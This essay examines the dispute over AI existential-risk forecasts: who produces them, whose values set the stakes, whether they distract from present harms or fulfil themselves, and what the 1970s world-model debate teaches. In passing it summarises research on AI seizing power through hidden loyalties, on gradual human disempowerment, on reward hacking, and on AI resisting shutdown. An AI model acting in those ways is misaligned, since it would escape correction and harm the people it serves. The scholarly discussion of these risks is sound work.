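# Whose futures AI safety forecasts describe, and who decides what is at stake

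## What the dispute is about

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems. Meta's leaders had not signed, as the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out.

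In June the editors of the science journal *Nature* took the opposite view in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial to attack it, and singles out its charge of "fearmongering". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, read the editorial as complaining that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to build AI and lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

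The dispute is over which of AI's dangers should come first when money and attention are short, and over who decides. Nobody in this exchange defended ignoring present harms. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that dealing with the damage AI already does is crucial, and Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME that August, that people can discuss both these harms and doomsday risks.

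### The terms

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. AI ethics is research and policy work on the harms and injustices of AI systems in use, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The two fields tend to diagnose problems differently. For example, a hiring program might turn down women more often than men. Going by Roytburg and Miller's (2025) sketch of the fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a safety researcher would look for a badly specified objective, and an ethics researcher would look to the social system whose old inequities the program now repeats at scale.

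Researchers disagree about which harms AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover every harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked, but they find that those researchers often talk as though only catastrophes from future systems counted. How the field is defined affects which researchers officials regard as experts and invite to speak.

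An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overturn would qualify even if everyone survived it. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the term mainly for extinction, since most of the argument about AI concerns extinction. This narrower meaning needs fewer value judgements, because people can agree on what extinction is far more easily than on which prospects humanity ought to have.

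Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Writers use these terms loosely. Price applies "AGI" to machines that reach or exceed human abilities on a wide range of tasks, while Swoboda and colleagues call the machines that exceed those abilities "superintelligence". A timeline (a forecast of when a given AI capability will arrive) is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies which kind of machine it covers.

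Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. A longtermist who counts future people equally with the living can give even a small chance of extinction enormous weight, but a person can fear extinction from AI without being a longtermist.

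### Where the concern came from

The central idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good wrote that a machine able to improve its own design could use each improvement to make the next and soon surpass its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) developed a theory of how such a machine might behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought human extinction into academic philosophy with a 2002 essay and reached far more readers with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Elon Musk recommended on Twitter.

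Swoboda and colleagues lay out the argument in steps. Designers struggle to state exactly what they want from a machine. Staying switched on and gathering resources will help the machine achieve whatever goal it ends up with, so it has a reason to do both. If it has also improved itself far beyond human ability, people who discover that its goal is wrong may no longer be able to correct it. People could also cause a catastrophe by using much less capable AI to design biological or chemical weapons.

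In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, recast part of this worry as five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task its designers wanted. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes philanthropists from the effective altruism movement paying for safety research, and members taking posts in government and at the leading laboratories. Company heads already knew of the concern. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit to make AI benefit humanity, and former OpenAI executives later started Anthropic as a more safety-minded rival. During 2023, Price notes, the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and in November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

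O'Sullivan concludes that the idea spread because a well-resourced movement gave it money and access to power, not because experts broadly agreed that it was the most urgent problem. Price stresses that the concern is shared by people far from the fringe, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Both could be right, since funding can help an idea reach ministers while the same idea persuades leading scientists on its merits.

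### Five claims in one critique

Critics usually make several complaints at once, and their opponents tend to answer them at once too. Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the critics' case as a single "Distraction Argument". Talk of existential risk, on this reconstruction, has four effects:

- it raises hype and investment;
- it lets executives dominate policy discussion while they press for self-regulation;
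- it lets companies steer the public towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

Critics conclude that these effects distract from real harms today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether, if both are true, it would draw attention away from present harms. Those are good questions, but if talk of extinction draws money into building AGI or gives executives control over policy, critics have a complaint whether or not it distracts anyone from bias. It helps to separate the critique into five claims.

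The authorship claim is that a narrow, unrepresentative group produces the influential forecasts. Schneier on Security (2023) describes a technology elite with enormous power over the conversation, some of whom follow effective altruism and longtermism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues as finding close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and policy influence out of proportion to the group's size. The claim gains support if the forecasts that officials cite come from people who share employers, funders and meeting places, and more support if researchers outside that circle forecast something different. It loses support if outsiders, asked independently, give much the same answers. Professors at Tsinghua University, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Taiwan's Audrey Tang all signed the 2023 statement,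 so endorsement reaches well past one movement, but the signatures don't show who produced the forecast behind it. "Unrepresentative" also needs a comparison group, because a survey could show that the forecasters represent their profession even if they are quite unlike everyone else.

According to the values claim, the way people define the stakes depends on values that others contest. The day after the statement appeared, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the signatories had singled out extinction, when a pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. One way to test the values claim is to change the moral assumptions while holding the facts fixed. If extinction from AI then becomes a lower priority, its original ranking depended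 on those assumptions. The claim is weaker if extinction stays near the top under very different moral outlooks.

Price's argument does not depend on longtermism. In ordinary safety practice, the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Because eight billion living people are at stake, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This seems a sound reason to take the danger seriously, but deciding how much to spend on an uncertain catastrophe when a smaller harm is certain still depends on the contested values.

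The distraction claim is that attention to future catastrophe reduces concern or resources for present harms. It could be true of individuals but not of institutions, or the reverse. If it is true of individuals, people should worry less about bias or lost jobs after reading about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments of this kind and reported the result in their title, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. For institutions, Roytburg and Miller describe the worry as a diversion of talent, funding and attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the question of funding, expertise and regulatory attention. That seems right, since people who worry about one harm can still worry about another, but money that a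 grant committee spends on one is no longer available for the other.

President Biden's executive order on AI shows how hard the institutional version is to judge. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order as evidence against distraction because it deals with bias, fraud and job displacement. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. O'Sullivan cites the same order as evidence of distraction because its strongest duties fall on developers of very large models and future systems above a threshold of computing power. Both descriptions can be accurate. A policy can mention a harm without requiring anyone to act on it, so binding duties, budgets and staff are better evidence, ideally compared with an estimate of what they would have been if nobody had talked about extinction.

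The self-fulfilment claim is that forecasts of imminent or inevitable AGI help to bring it about. O'Sullivan describes a loop in which investors pay because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation so as not to handicap their domestic champions. To support the claim, a critic needs cases in which a forecast changed investment, researchers' choices of employer or regulation, and the change would not have happened otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence of such an effect on investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. O'Sullivan's own history raises another difficulty, because since at least the mid-twentieth century researchers have promised human-level AI within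 a couple of decades, and the promise alone did not produce it.

The authority claim concerns future narratives, which are accounts of what AI will bring that also imply what matters and who should act. Critics hold that these narratives leave decisions to companies and a few states or experts. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The essays present people in poorer countries as beneficiaries but give them no part in deciding what AGI should be or which risks are acceptable. AI companies also write safety frameworks, which set out when a dangerous model obliges them to act. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that the companies write these themselves, without public deliberation.

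The authority claim would gain support if decisions passed to companies or chosen experts because officials accepted such a narrative. It would lose support if officials used the same narrative to constrain companies, or if companies got their way for older reasons, such as wealth. Swoboda and colleagues favour this last explanation, noting that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy, typically by playing risks down. A prediction of doom also doesn't clearly support company control. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* concluded that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centres and hand everything to national governments.

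### Why one answer does not settle the others

None of the five claims implies that the forecasts are false, though some critics add that charge. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that existential-risk claims lack empirical support and that the real dangers are surveillance and concentrated power. But a narrow group can be right. Price recalls the engineer Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues, who warned in 1986 that cold weather made the space shuttle *Challenger* too dangerous to launch. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price admits that the comparison is limited, because those engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody forecasting AGI has AGI to examine. The narrowness of a group of forecasters matters more when there is less evidence to check their forecasts against.

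The other claims can also be true or false independently of one another. A broad and varied group could issue a forecast that rests on contested values. A story about extinction could lead a foundation to redirect its grants without making any reader less worried about other problems. Companies could gain authority from a promise of abundance as well as from a threat of doom.

Each kind of evidence therefore has a limited reach.

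| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of how predictions change behaviour | Self-fulfilment: whether a mechanism could work | How often it operates |
| Analysis of moral arguments | Values: whether the priority survives a change of moral assumptions | Which values forecasters actually hold |
| Close reading of papers and policy documents | Values and authority: whose futures appear, and who acts in them | Whether any decision followed from the text |
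| Surveys of experts | Authorship: whether the wider field forecasts something different | Whether anyone's forecast is accurate |
| Co-authorship and funding records | Authorship; distraction among institutions | What funders would otherwise have done |
| Experiments with readers | Distraction among individuals | What governments and funders do |
| Public opinion surveys | Authorship and values: whether wider publics share the forecasters' priorities | Whether officials listen |
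| Case histories of decisions | Authority; self-fulfilment; distraction among institutions | How typical each case is |

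## How a forecast can change the present

A forecast about people can reach the people it describes. A forecast is performative if it changes what people do and so alters the chance that it comes true. For example, if a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail frightens enough depositors into withdrawing their savings, the bank fails. A performative forecast can also make itself less likely to come true, as when a flood warning gets people to raise the river bank in time.

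Critics of AGI forecasts describe four ways the forecasts might help bring AGI about. The forecasts can attract money and staff, and they can become part of governments' long-term plans. They can also make AGI seem inevitable, so that people stop discussing whether to build it, and they can create urgency that favours whoever can act fastest.

### Money and staff

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology affect people before the technology works. For example, a laboratory might announce that an important machine is coming. Investors put in money, partly because they fear missing out, and researchers take the jobs that money creates. The growing field then looks like proof that the announcement was sound, which brings in more investors. This can happen without anyone lying or acting foolishly, because each person may be responding sensibly to what everyone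 else seems to believe.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies these ideas to AGI in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. He describes ordinary hype as centred on a product, reliant on the fear that an opportunity is about to close, and often ending in disappointment. Promoters of a narrowly defined technology such as insulin would struggle to recover from a failure, because they have only one thing to promise. AGI's promoters can always promise something else, because nobody has settled what AGI will be for. He calls the result "deep hype", meaning promises of civilisational change set so far in an undefined future that almost nobody can check them today.

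He lists nine uncertainties that sustain these promises. Four concern what AGI means, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The term is loose enough that, according to press reports he cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had brought in at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that condition with a very popular product that nobody would call generally intelligent.

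His point about dates is weaker. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In June 2025 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that it would begin to happen in 2030. Anyone can check both forecasts within a few years. They were made 14 years apart, but their dates differ by only two years, which hardly fits the picture of a horizon that keeps receding. Dario Amodei's forecast from October 2024 supports his point better. Amodei said that AGI could come as early as 2026 or could take much longer, and it's hard to think of anything that would prove that wrong.

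Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as a stated purpose. It was then the largest funding round by any private technology company. It is not clear whether investors were drawn by the promise of AGI or by OpenAI's existing product. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2020 that larger models performed better, and ChatGPT's success seemed to confirm this. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks these results made a story about AGI more credible. Swoboda and colleagues, who credit ChatGPT with the investment boom, would presumably answer that investors were responding to evidence.

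Choosing between these explanations would require comparing companies with similar products but different promises. Belsunces Gonçalves interprets a selection of public statements, which can show what company leaders promised but not what the promises caused. He also gets the order of two events wrong. He credits a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with a worldwide wave of media coverage, but he dates the letter six days after the hearing. It came out on 22 March, almost eight weeks before the hearing.

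O'Sullivan argues that forecasts also affect careers. Young researchers follow money and prestige, so they choose questions about superintelligence over questions about present harms. People who might have worked on making AI's decisions explainable instead join laboratories that build ever larger language models. If he is right, forecasts of AGI can do harm by changing which technologies exist, but they won't be self-fulfilling if the method can't produce AGI, however many people work on it.

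### Futures that governments build in

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of a desirable or feared future, supported by institutions. That support makes it harder to change than an expectation, which can disappear after a bad year. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, which had built different institutions around the same physics. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that would keep a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a route to national development.

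A forecast changes the present mostly through bureaucracy. Once a ministry has a budget, staff and targets for a particular future, its officials can continue without justifying the work, and anyone who doubts the forecast has to give them a reason to stop. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project that President Trump endorsed and that its supporters justify by the need to stay competitive in AI. The data centres will still be there if the forecast fails. O'Sullivan argues that private firms keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, while the public bears the cost of power-hungry data centres and a redirected industrial policy if they don't.

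Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "sociotechnical fiction" for an imagined technology that scientists and companies present as though it were already real. People don't recognise the story as a story because it comes from laboratories. He says that AGI works as such a fiction precisely because it is not technically feasible, although elsewhere he calls its feasibility controversial. His argument doesn't require AGI to be infeasible, because plans for feasible projects also direct money and labour towards things that don't yet exist, as an engineer's drawings do for an unbuilt bridge.

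### Inevitability and hurry

Executives often say that AGI is coming whether anyone likes it or not. O'Sullivan calls the effect of such talk the manufacture of inevitability. If AGI will arrive regardless, a proposal not to build it sounds naive. Fewer people then make that proposal, so officials who look for alternatives find hardly any, which seems to confirm that none existed. The remaining questions are who builds AGI and how fast.

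He finds the same effect in the field's vocabulary. "Alignment", which means making AI systems do what people want, presupposes that superhuman AI will exist and that the problem is technical rather than political. "Compute", or computing power, has become a resource for states to stockpile, like oil. The usual forecast of five to twenty years is soon enough to justify heavy spending now, but nobody has to answer for it yet.

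O'Sullivan also lists options that get too little attention as a result. Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand already run data projects that require a community's collective consent. Unions have negotiated clauses on the software that manages their members. A city could give a citizens' assembly real authority over facial recognition, and a legislature could require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. A government that expected AGI in five years could still adopt all of these options, and might have more reason to.

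The events of 2023 make it hard to blame belief in AGI alone for closing the debate. The pause letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a complete shutdown. These proposals were among the most drastic anyone had made, and they came from people who took the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously. They believed that AGI would arrive if nobody intervened. Only the belief that it will arrive whatever anyone does removes the option of not building it.

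Belsunces Gonçalves blurs this difference when he counts Yudkowsky among the "cyberlibertarians", his word for people who think that technology and free markets bring freedom and that democratic governments get in the way. Someone with those views would be unlikely to ask for a worldwide shutdown.

Hurry has a more direct effect on who decides. If a choice has to be made this month, people who can act that quickly have an advantage over legislatures, courts and public consultations. O'Sullivan says that when extinction is at stake, public deliberation comes to look like a luxury. Hopeful forecasts can create the same pressure. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that any slowing of AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder".

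Hurry helps companies when the state has no powers ready to halt a training run, or when the companies are already selling the remedy. A government with the staff and legal powers to halt one could act as fast as any developer. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Worldcoin, which offers identity checks and financial services for a world full of AI. Worldcoin is a venture of Sam Altman, whose other company is trying to build that AI.

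O'Sullivan's own account suggests that these stories have limited influence. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set talk of superintelligence aside when it conflicts with the interests of capital. If so, those interests may explain much of what he elsewhere attributes to the stories.

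### A game between two developers

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates when a story can affect what developers do and when incentives make it irrelevant. Two developers each choose to be careful or to race without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs for one developer, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
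| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

The developer's best outcome, worth 4, is for both to be careful, and its worst, worth 0, is to be careful while the rival races. Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to the rival racing. Being careful is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*. Racing is better when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/3.

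Suppose the developer first thinks there is a 25% chance that the rival will race. Being careful is worth 3.0 and racing 2.75, so the developer is careful. Then a story about an unstoppable race raises the estimate to 40%. Being careful is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the developer races, though only its belief about the rival has changed. If the rival has read the same story and reasoned the same way, both race, and the story comes true because they believed it. Each then gets 2 instead of 4.

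If racing against a careful rival were worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market, the story would still raise the estimate from 25% to 40%, but it would not change any decision. Racing would then be worth 5 − 3*p*, which is more than 4 − 4*p* for every possible value of *p*, so the developer would race even if it were certain that the rival would be careful. At 25% the comparison is 4.25 against 3.0, and at 40% it is 3.8 against 2.4.

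If racing against a careful rival has a payoff of *t*, and *t* is below 4, the developer races when *p* is above (4 − *t*)/(6 − *t*). A story that raises *p* from 25% to 40% changes the choice only if that threshold lies between those figures, which requires *t* to be between about 2.7 and 3.3. Below that range the developer stays careful after hearing the story, and above it the developer was already racing. Whether a forecast of a race fulfils itself therefore depends on the incentives, and in this game it does so only within a fairly narrow range of *t*.

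This makes the self-fulfilment claim hard to test from outside. Whether *t* is 3 or 5, an observer would see a forecast of a race followed by a race. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the American military, already write about an AGI arms race with China, and O'Sullivan describes companies that justify their speed by pointing to less careful rivals. A developer that expects the winner to take all would race anyway, and might still cite its rivals as the reason.

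The two cases also call for different remedies. When *t* is 3, both developers would be careful if inspectors could show each that the other was being careful. When *t* is 5, that reassurance wouldn't be enough, and somebody would have to change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 on anyone who races would lower the payoffs from racing to 3.5 and 0.5. The developer would then be careful as long as it thought the rival less than 50% likely to race. A penalty above 2 would make it careful whatever it expected the rival to do.

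In reality, there are more than two developers, they choose again every few months, and they can race a little or a lot. Those complications would move the thresholds, but a change in what people believe would still matter only if some decision depended on it.

### Two models of the world's future

People had a similar argument about forecasts in the 1970s. In April 1968 the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought thirty scientists, economists, businessmen and civil servants from ten countries together in Rome. The meeting led to the Club of Rome, whose members believed that the world's problems had become too entangled for existing institutions to handle. The club started a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with funding from the Volkswagen Foundation. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the findings to the public.

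*The Limits to Growth* describes a computer model that followed five quantities: population, farm production, natural resources, industrial production and pollution. Meadows and colleagues ran it under several sets of assumptions to see which futures were possible. In one run, they held population constant after 1975 by setting births equal to deaths and left everything else as in the standard run. Industry kept growing exponentially, as did food and services per person, until non-renewable resources ran out and the industrial system suddenly collapsed. The model could reach a lasting balance only if people limited material production as well as population.

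A group of Latin Americans had seen the model at a seminar in Rio de Janeiro and objected to its premises. They asked the Fundación Bariloche, a research institute in Argentina, to build a different one. Canada's International Development Research Centre financed the work, and the Club of Rome itself paid for the feasibility study. The resulting report was *Catastrophe or New Society?* (Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues, 1976).

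Its central reply to the forecasters was that catastrophe was "already a reality for the majority of mankind". Nearly two-thirds of humanity lived in poverty, and hunger, illiteracy, early death and bad housing were common in poorer countries. Herrera and colleagues thought it absurd to ask people close to subsistence to worry about the distant future. They also argued that the main obstacles were political rather than physical, and came from the unequal distribution of power between and within nations.

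They changed the assumptions in several places:

- **Resources.** A separate study of minerals, energy and pollution persuaded the team that no absolute physical limit would stand in the way for the foreseeable future. The mathematical model then dealt mainly with production, and didn't have to end in the exhaustion of resources.
- **Population.** The size of the population depended on living conditions inside the model. Herrera and colleagues held that better conditions were the only adequate way to slow its growth, and reported that their runs essentially confirmed this.
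- **The goal.** At each point in a run, the model divided capital and labour between food, housing, education, other consumption and new equipment so as to make life expectancy at birth as long as possible. Most models of the kind maximised an economic measure such as national income.
- **Geography.** The model treated the rich countries as one bloc and split the rest into Latin America, Africa and Asia, each relying mainly on its own resources.
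- **Politics.** From 1980 every region would begin to adopt policies that led towards an egalitarian society in which consumption was not an end in itself.

With these changes, the result was no longer collapse. Herrera and colleagues argued that a world that met everyone's basic needs was physically feasible, and carried their projections to 2060. They did not say how the world would adopt the policies, because they thought history made such processes very hard to predict.

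The two results are compatible, because Meadows and colleagues asked what would happen if growth continued, while Herrera and colleagues asked what a reorganised society could achieve. They also agreed that part of the remedy was for rich countries to slow their growth. Herrera and colleagues complained that influential circles in those countries saw population growth in the Third World as the main problem. Those circles may have held that view, but the run with a constant population gives it little support.

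Amílcar Herrera, who directed the project, went further in a 1974 symposium talk at IIASA, an international research institute near Vienna. In the talk, published in *Latin American World Model*, he argued that projecting trends is not really different from setting goals, because anyone who extends the present into the future has taken a position on whether it should continue. His example was Thomas Malthus, the English economist who predicted that population would outrun resources. Herrera said that for much of the nineteenth century, Britain's dominant classes used this theory to keep wages and social policy where they wanted them, by presenting misery as a law of nature rather than a consequence of how society was organised.

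Herrera was right that choosing what to hold constant is partly a choice of values. A modeller who fixes the distribution of wealth and varies only the birth rate has decided that the solution should come from changing the birth rate. But Herrera overstated his case. Whether resources will run out if growth continues doesn't depend on what the modeller hopes for. The Bariloche team's own judgement that resources would last for the foreseeable future could also have been wrong, however committed the team was to equality.

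A critic of AI forecasts who starts from present poverty or exploitation may rank the dangers differently, but the new ranking is not evidence of how likely extinction is.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Meadows and colleagues did not want their forecast of collapse to come true. According to the Club of Rome's summary of *The Limits to Growth*, they held that humanity could easily avoid overshooting the planet's limits if it decided to act. People who warn about AI often want to prevent what they forecast, too. If a forecast of disaster leads governments to inspect dangerous systems, or developers to slow down, it becomes less likely to come true.

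The game can represent this too. In the version where racing against a careful rival has a payoff of 3, a warning could convince the developer that a race would end as badly for the racers as for anyone left behind. The payoff when both race would then fall from 2 to 0, making the expected payoff 3(1 − *p*) for racing and 4(1 − *p*) for being careful. The developer would do better to be careful unless it were certain that its rival would race. This would hold even if the warning also raised its estimate of *p* from 25% to 40%.

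But the warning fails if racing against a careful rival has a payoff of 5, because the comparison is then between 5(1 − *p*) for racing and 4(1 − *p*) for being careful. Self-defeating forecasts therefore depend on incentives as much as self-fulfilling ones do.

A warning can also make a developer more willing to race. O'Sullivan thinks OpenAI's public position amounts to saying it must build AGI before someone less responsible does. In the game, a developer with this view gives losing to a reckless rival a payoff below 0. If that payoff is −2 and the others are as in the table, the threshold for racing falls from 1/3 to 1/5. A developer that sees a 25% chance that its rival will race would now race too, even though its opinion of the rival hasn't changed. So a warning can encourage caution or speed, depending on whether the danger seems to lie in the race itself or in the wrong person winning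 it.

Successful warnings are hard to count. If people act and the disaster doesn't happen, the forecast looks like a false alarm, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had ignored it. Critics can therefore point to the race to build AI as proof that AI forecasts fulfil themselves, while defenders have to point to disasters that didn't occur. Neither side should count the whole record in its favour. The useful cases are decisions where evidence survives of what people planned to do before they heard the forecast.

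### Safety researchers on concentrated power

O'Sullivan calls the loss of democratic control the larger risk and says talk of superintelligence hides it. Some safety researchers study the concentration of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The danger would be greatest if the systems obeyed one person, if someone had built in a loyalty that others couldn't detect, or if only a few people had access to the most capable systems.

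*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger that requires no plot. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of that work, institutions would need people less and have less reason to look after them. Competition would push each institution to keep replacing people, even if most people disliked where this was leading. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future this way, which would count as an existential risk.

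These papers counter the charge that safety researchers have no interest in who holds power. They don't refute the authority claim, which is about the effects of narratives about the future, not what their writers care about. A researcher can fear a dictatorship and still recommend a policy that makes one easier to establish. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky tend to favour centralised approaches to AGI safety. A single national project might well end a race between developers, but it would also give its leaders the exclusive access to advanced AI that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

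## Whose losses count in arguments about existential risk

The values claim is a weaker objection to the fear of extinction than to the wider idea of existential risk, which also covers the loss of a good future. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) argue that researchers have built one contested picture of a good future into that idea. Both worked in the field when they circulated a first version in 2021, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They welcome research on extinction, but want researchers to do it differently.

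Their argument has four steps:

1. The usual definitions of existential risk measure loss against a particular vision of the future.
2. Most people alive today don't share that vision.
3. The vision affects what researchers recommend to governments, and everyone has to live with the results.
4. Researchers should therefore study catastrophe separately from the vision, and ordinary people should judge the recommendations.

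### The future that would be lost

Cremer and Kemp call the vision the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three moral views. Transhumanists see value in going beyond the present human condition, for example by living for centuries or as a computer simulation. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they count creating a happy person as a gain, just like helping an existing one. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long-run future. Someone who accepts all three views will place enormous value on a technologically advanced future full of happy posthuman minds, and will see an overwhelming duty not to lose it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many writers hold only some of these views.

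Cremer and Kemp's clearest evidence is Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which describes four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity could die out before it reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the highest possible levels of productivity and control over nature. It could survive without ever reaching maturity, reach it in a dismally flawed form that nobody can repair, or reach it and later permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom considers the last three comparable in seriousness to extinction. Living in peace and equality for the next billion years with roughly today's technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reasonably doubt that many people would put that in the same class as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

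The philosopher Toby Ord uses a more open definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. He would make humanity safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without already having some idea of what it is. They grant that people could agree to avoid extinction without first agreeing on that idea. But Ord also counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and a person who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality needn't see that as the loss of everything worth having. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, which journalists have repeatedly misreported as the chance of extinction.

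The evidence that few people share the vision is weaker. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but philosophers aren't typical of the public. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, with a median age in the early thirties. Because it covers only people who joined a transhumanist organisation, it doesn't show how many others would agree with one, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows. Their guess that few people share the vision is still plausible, because accepting all of it means holding three uncommon views at once. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, and object only to a field that relies on a single one while moral philosophers disagree so much.

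### Remedies and who judges them

Cremer and Kemp worry most about "response risk", the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe does serious harm itself. For example, fear of a sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear strike. They see a similar danger in Bostrom's later work on technologies that would destroy civilisation by default. He considered worldwide surveillance in which everyone wore a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials could send drones or police to stop a suspect. Bostrom was describing what an extreme case might require, but a government that wanted such powers could cite his work to justify them.

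They also argue that people who hold the techno-utopian view count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, and so rarely consider the simplest remedy, which is to stop developing the dangerous technology. This argument has held up less well, since the 2023 calls for a pause or a shutdown came largely from people who feared extinction.

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different forms of society, the causes of global catastrophes and the causes of extinction. Scientists could then study the causes without first agreeing on the ethics. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions, and to borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which consider how exposed and vulnerable people are as well as the hazards they face. They also want researchers with different values to join the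 field and citizens' assemblies to examine its policy recommendations. They expect this to make decisions better as well as fairer, citing theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform groups whose members perform better individually.

Dividing the subjects seems clearly right, since a scientist can estimate the chance of extinction without deciding what an unborn person is worth. The assemblies are harder to defend as a neutral procedure, because future people can't attend them. Living citizens may choose to consider future generations, as they do when deliberating about climate change, but they would be deciding how much weight to give people who have no vote.

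### What the unborn add to the arithmetic

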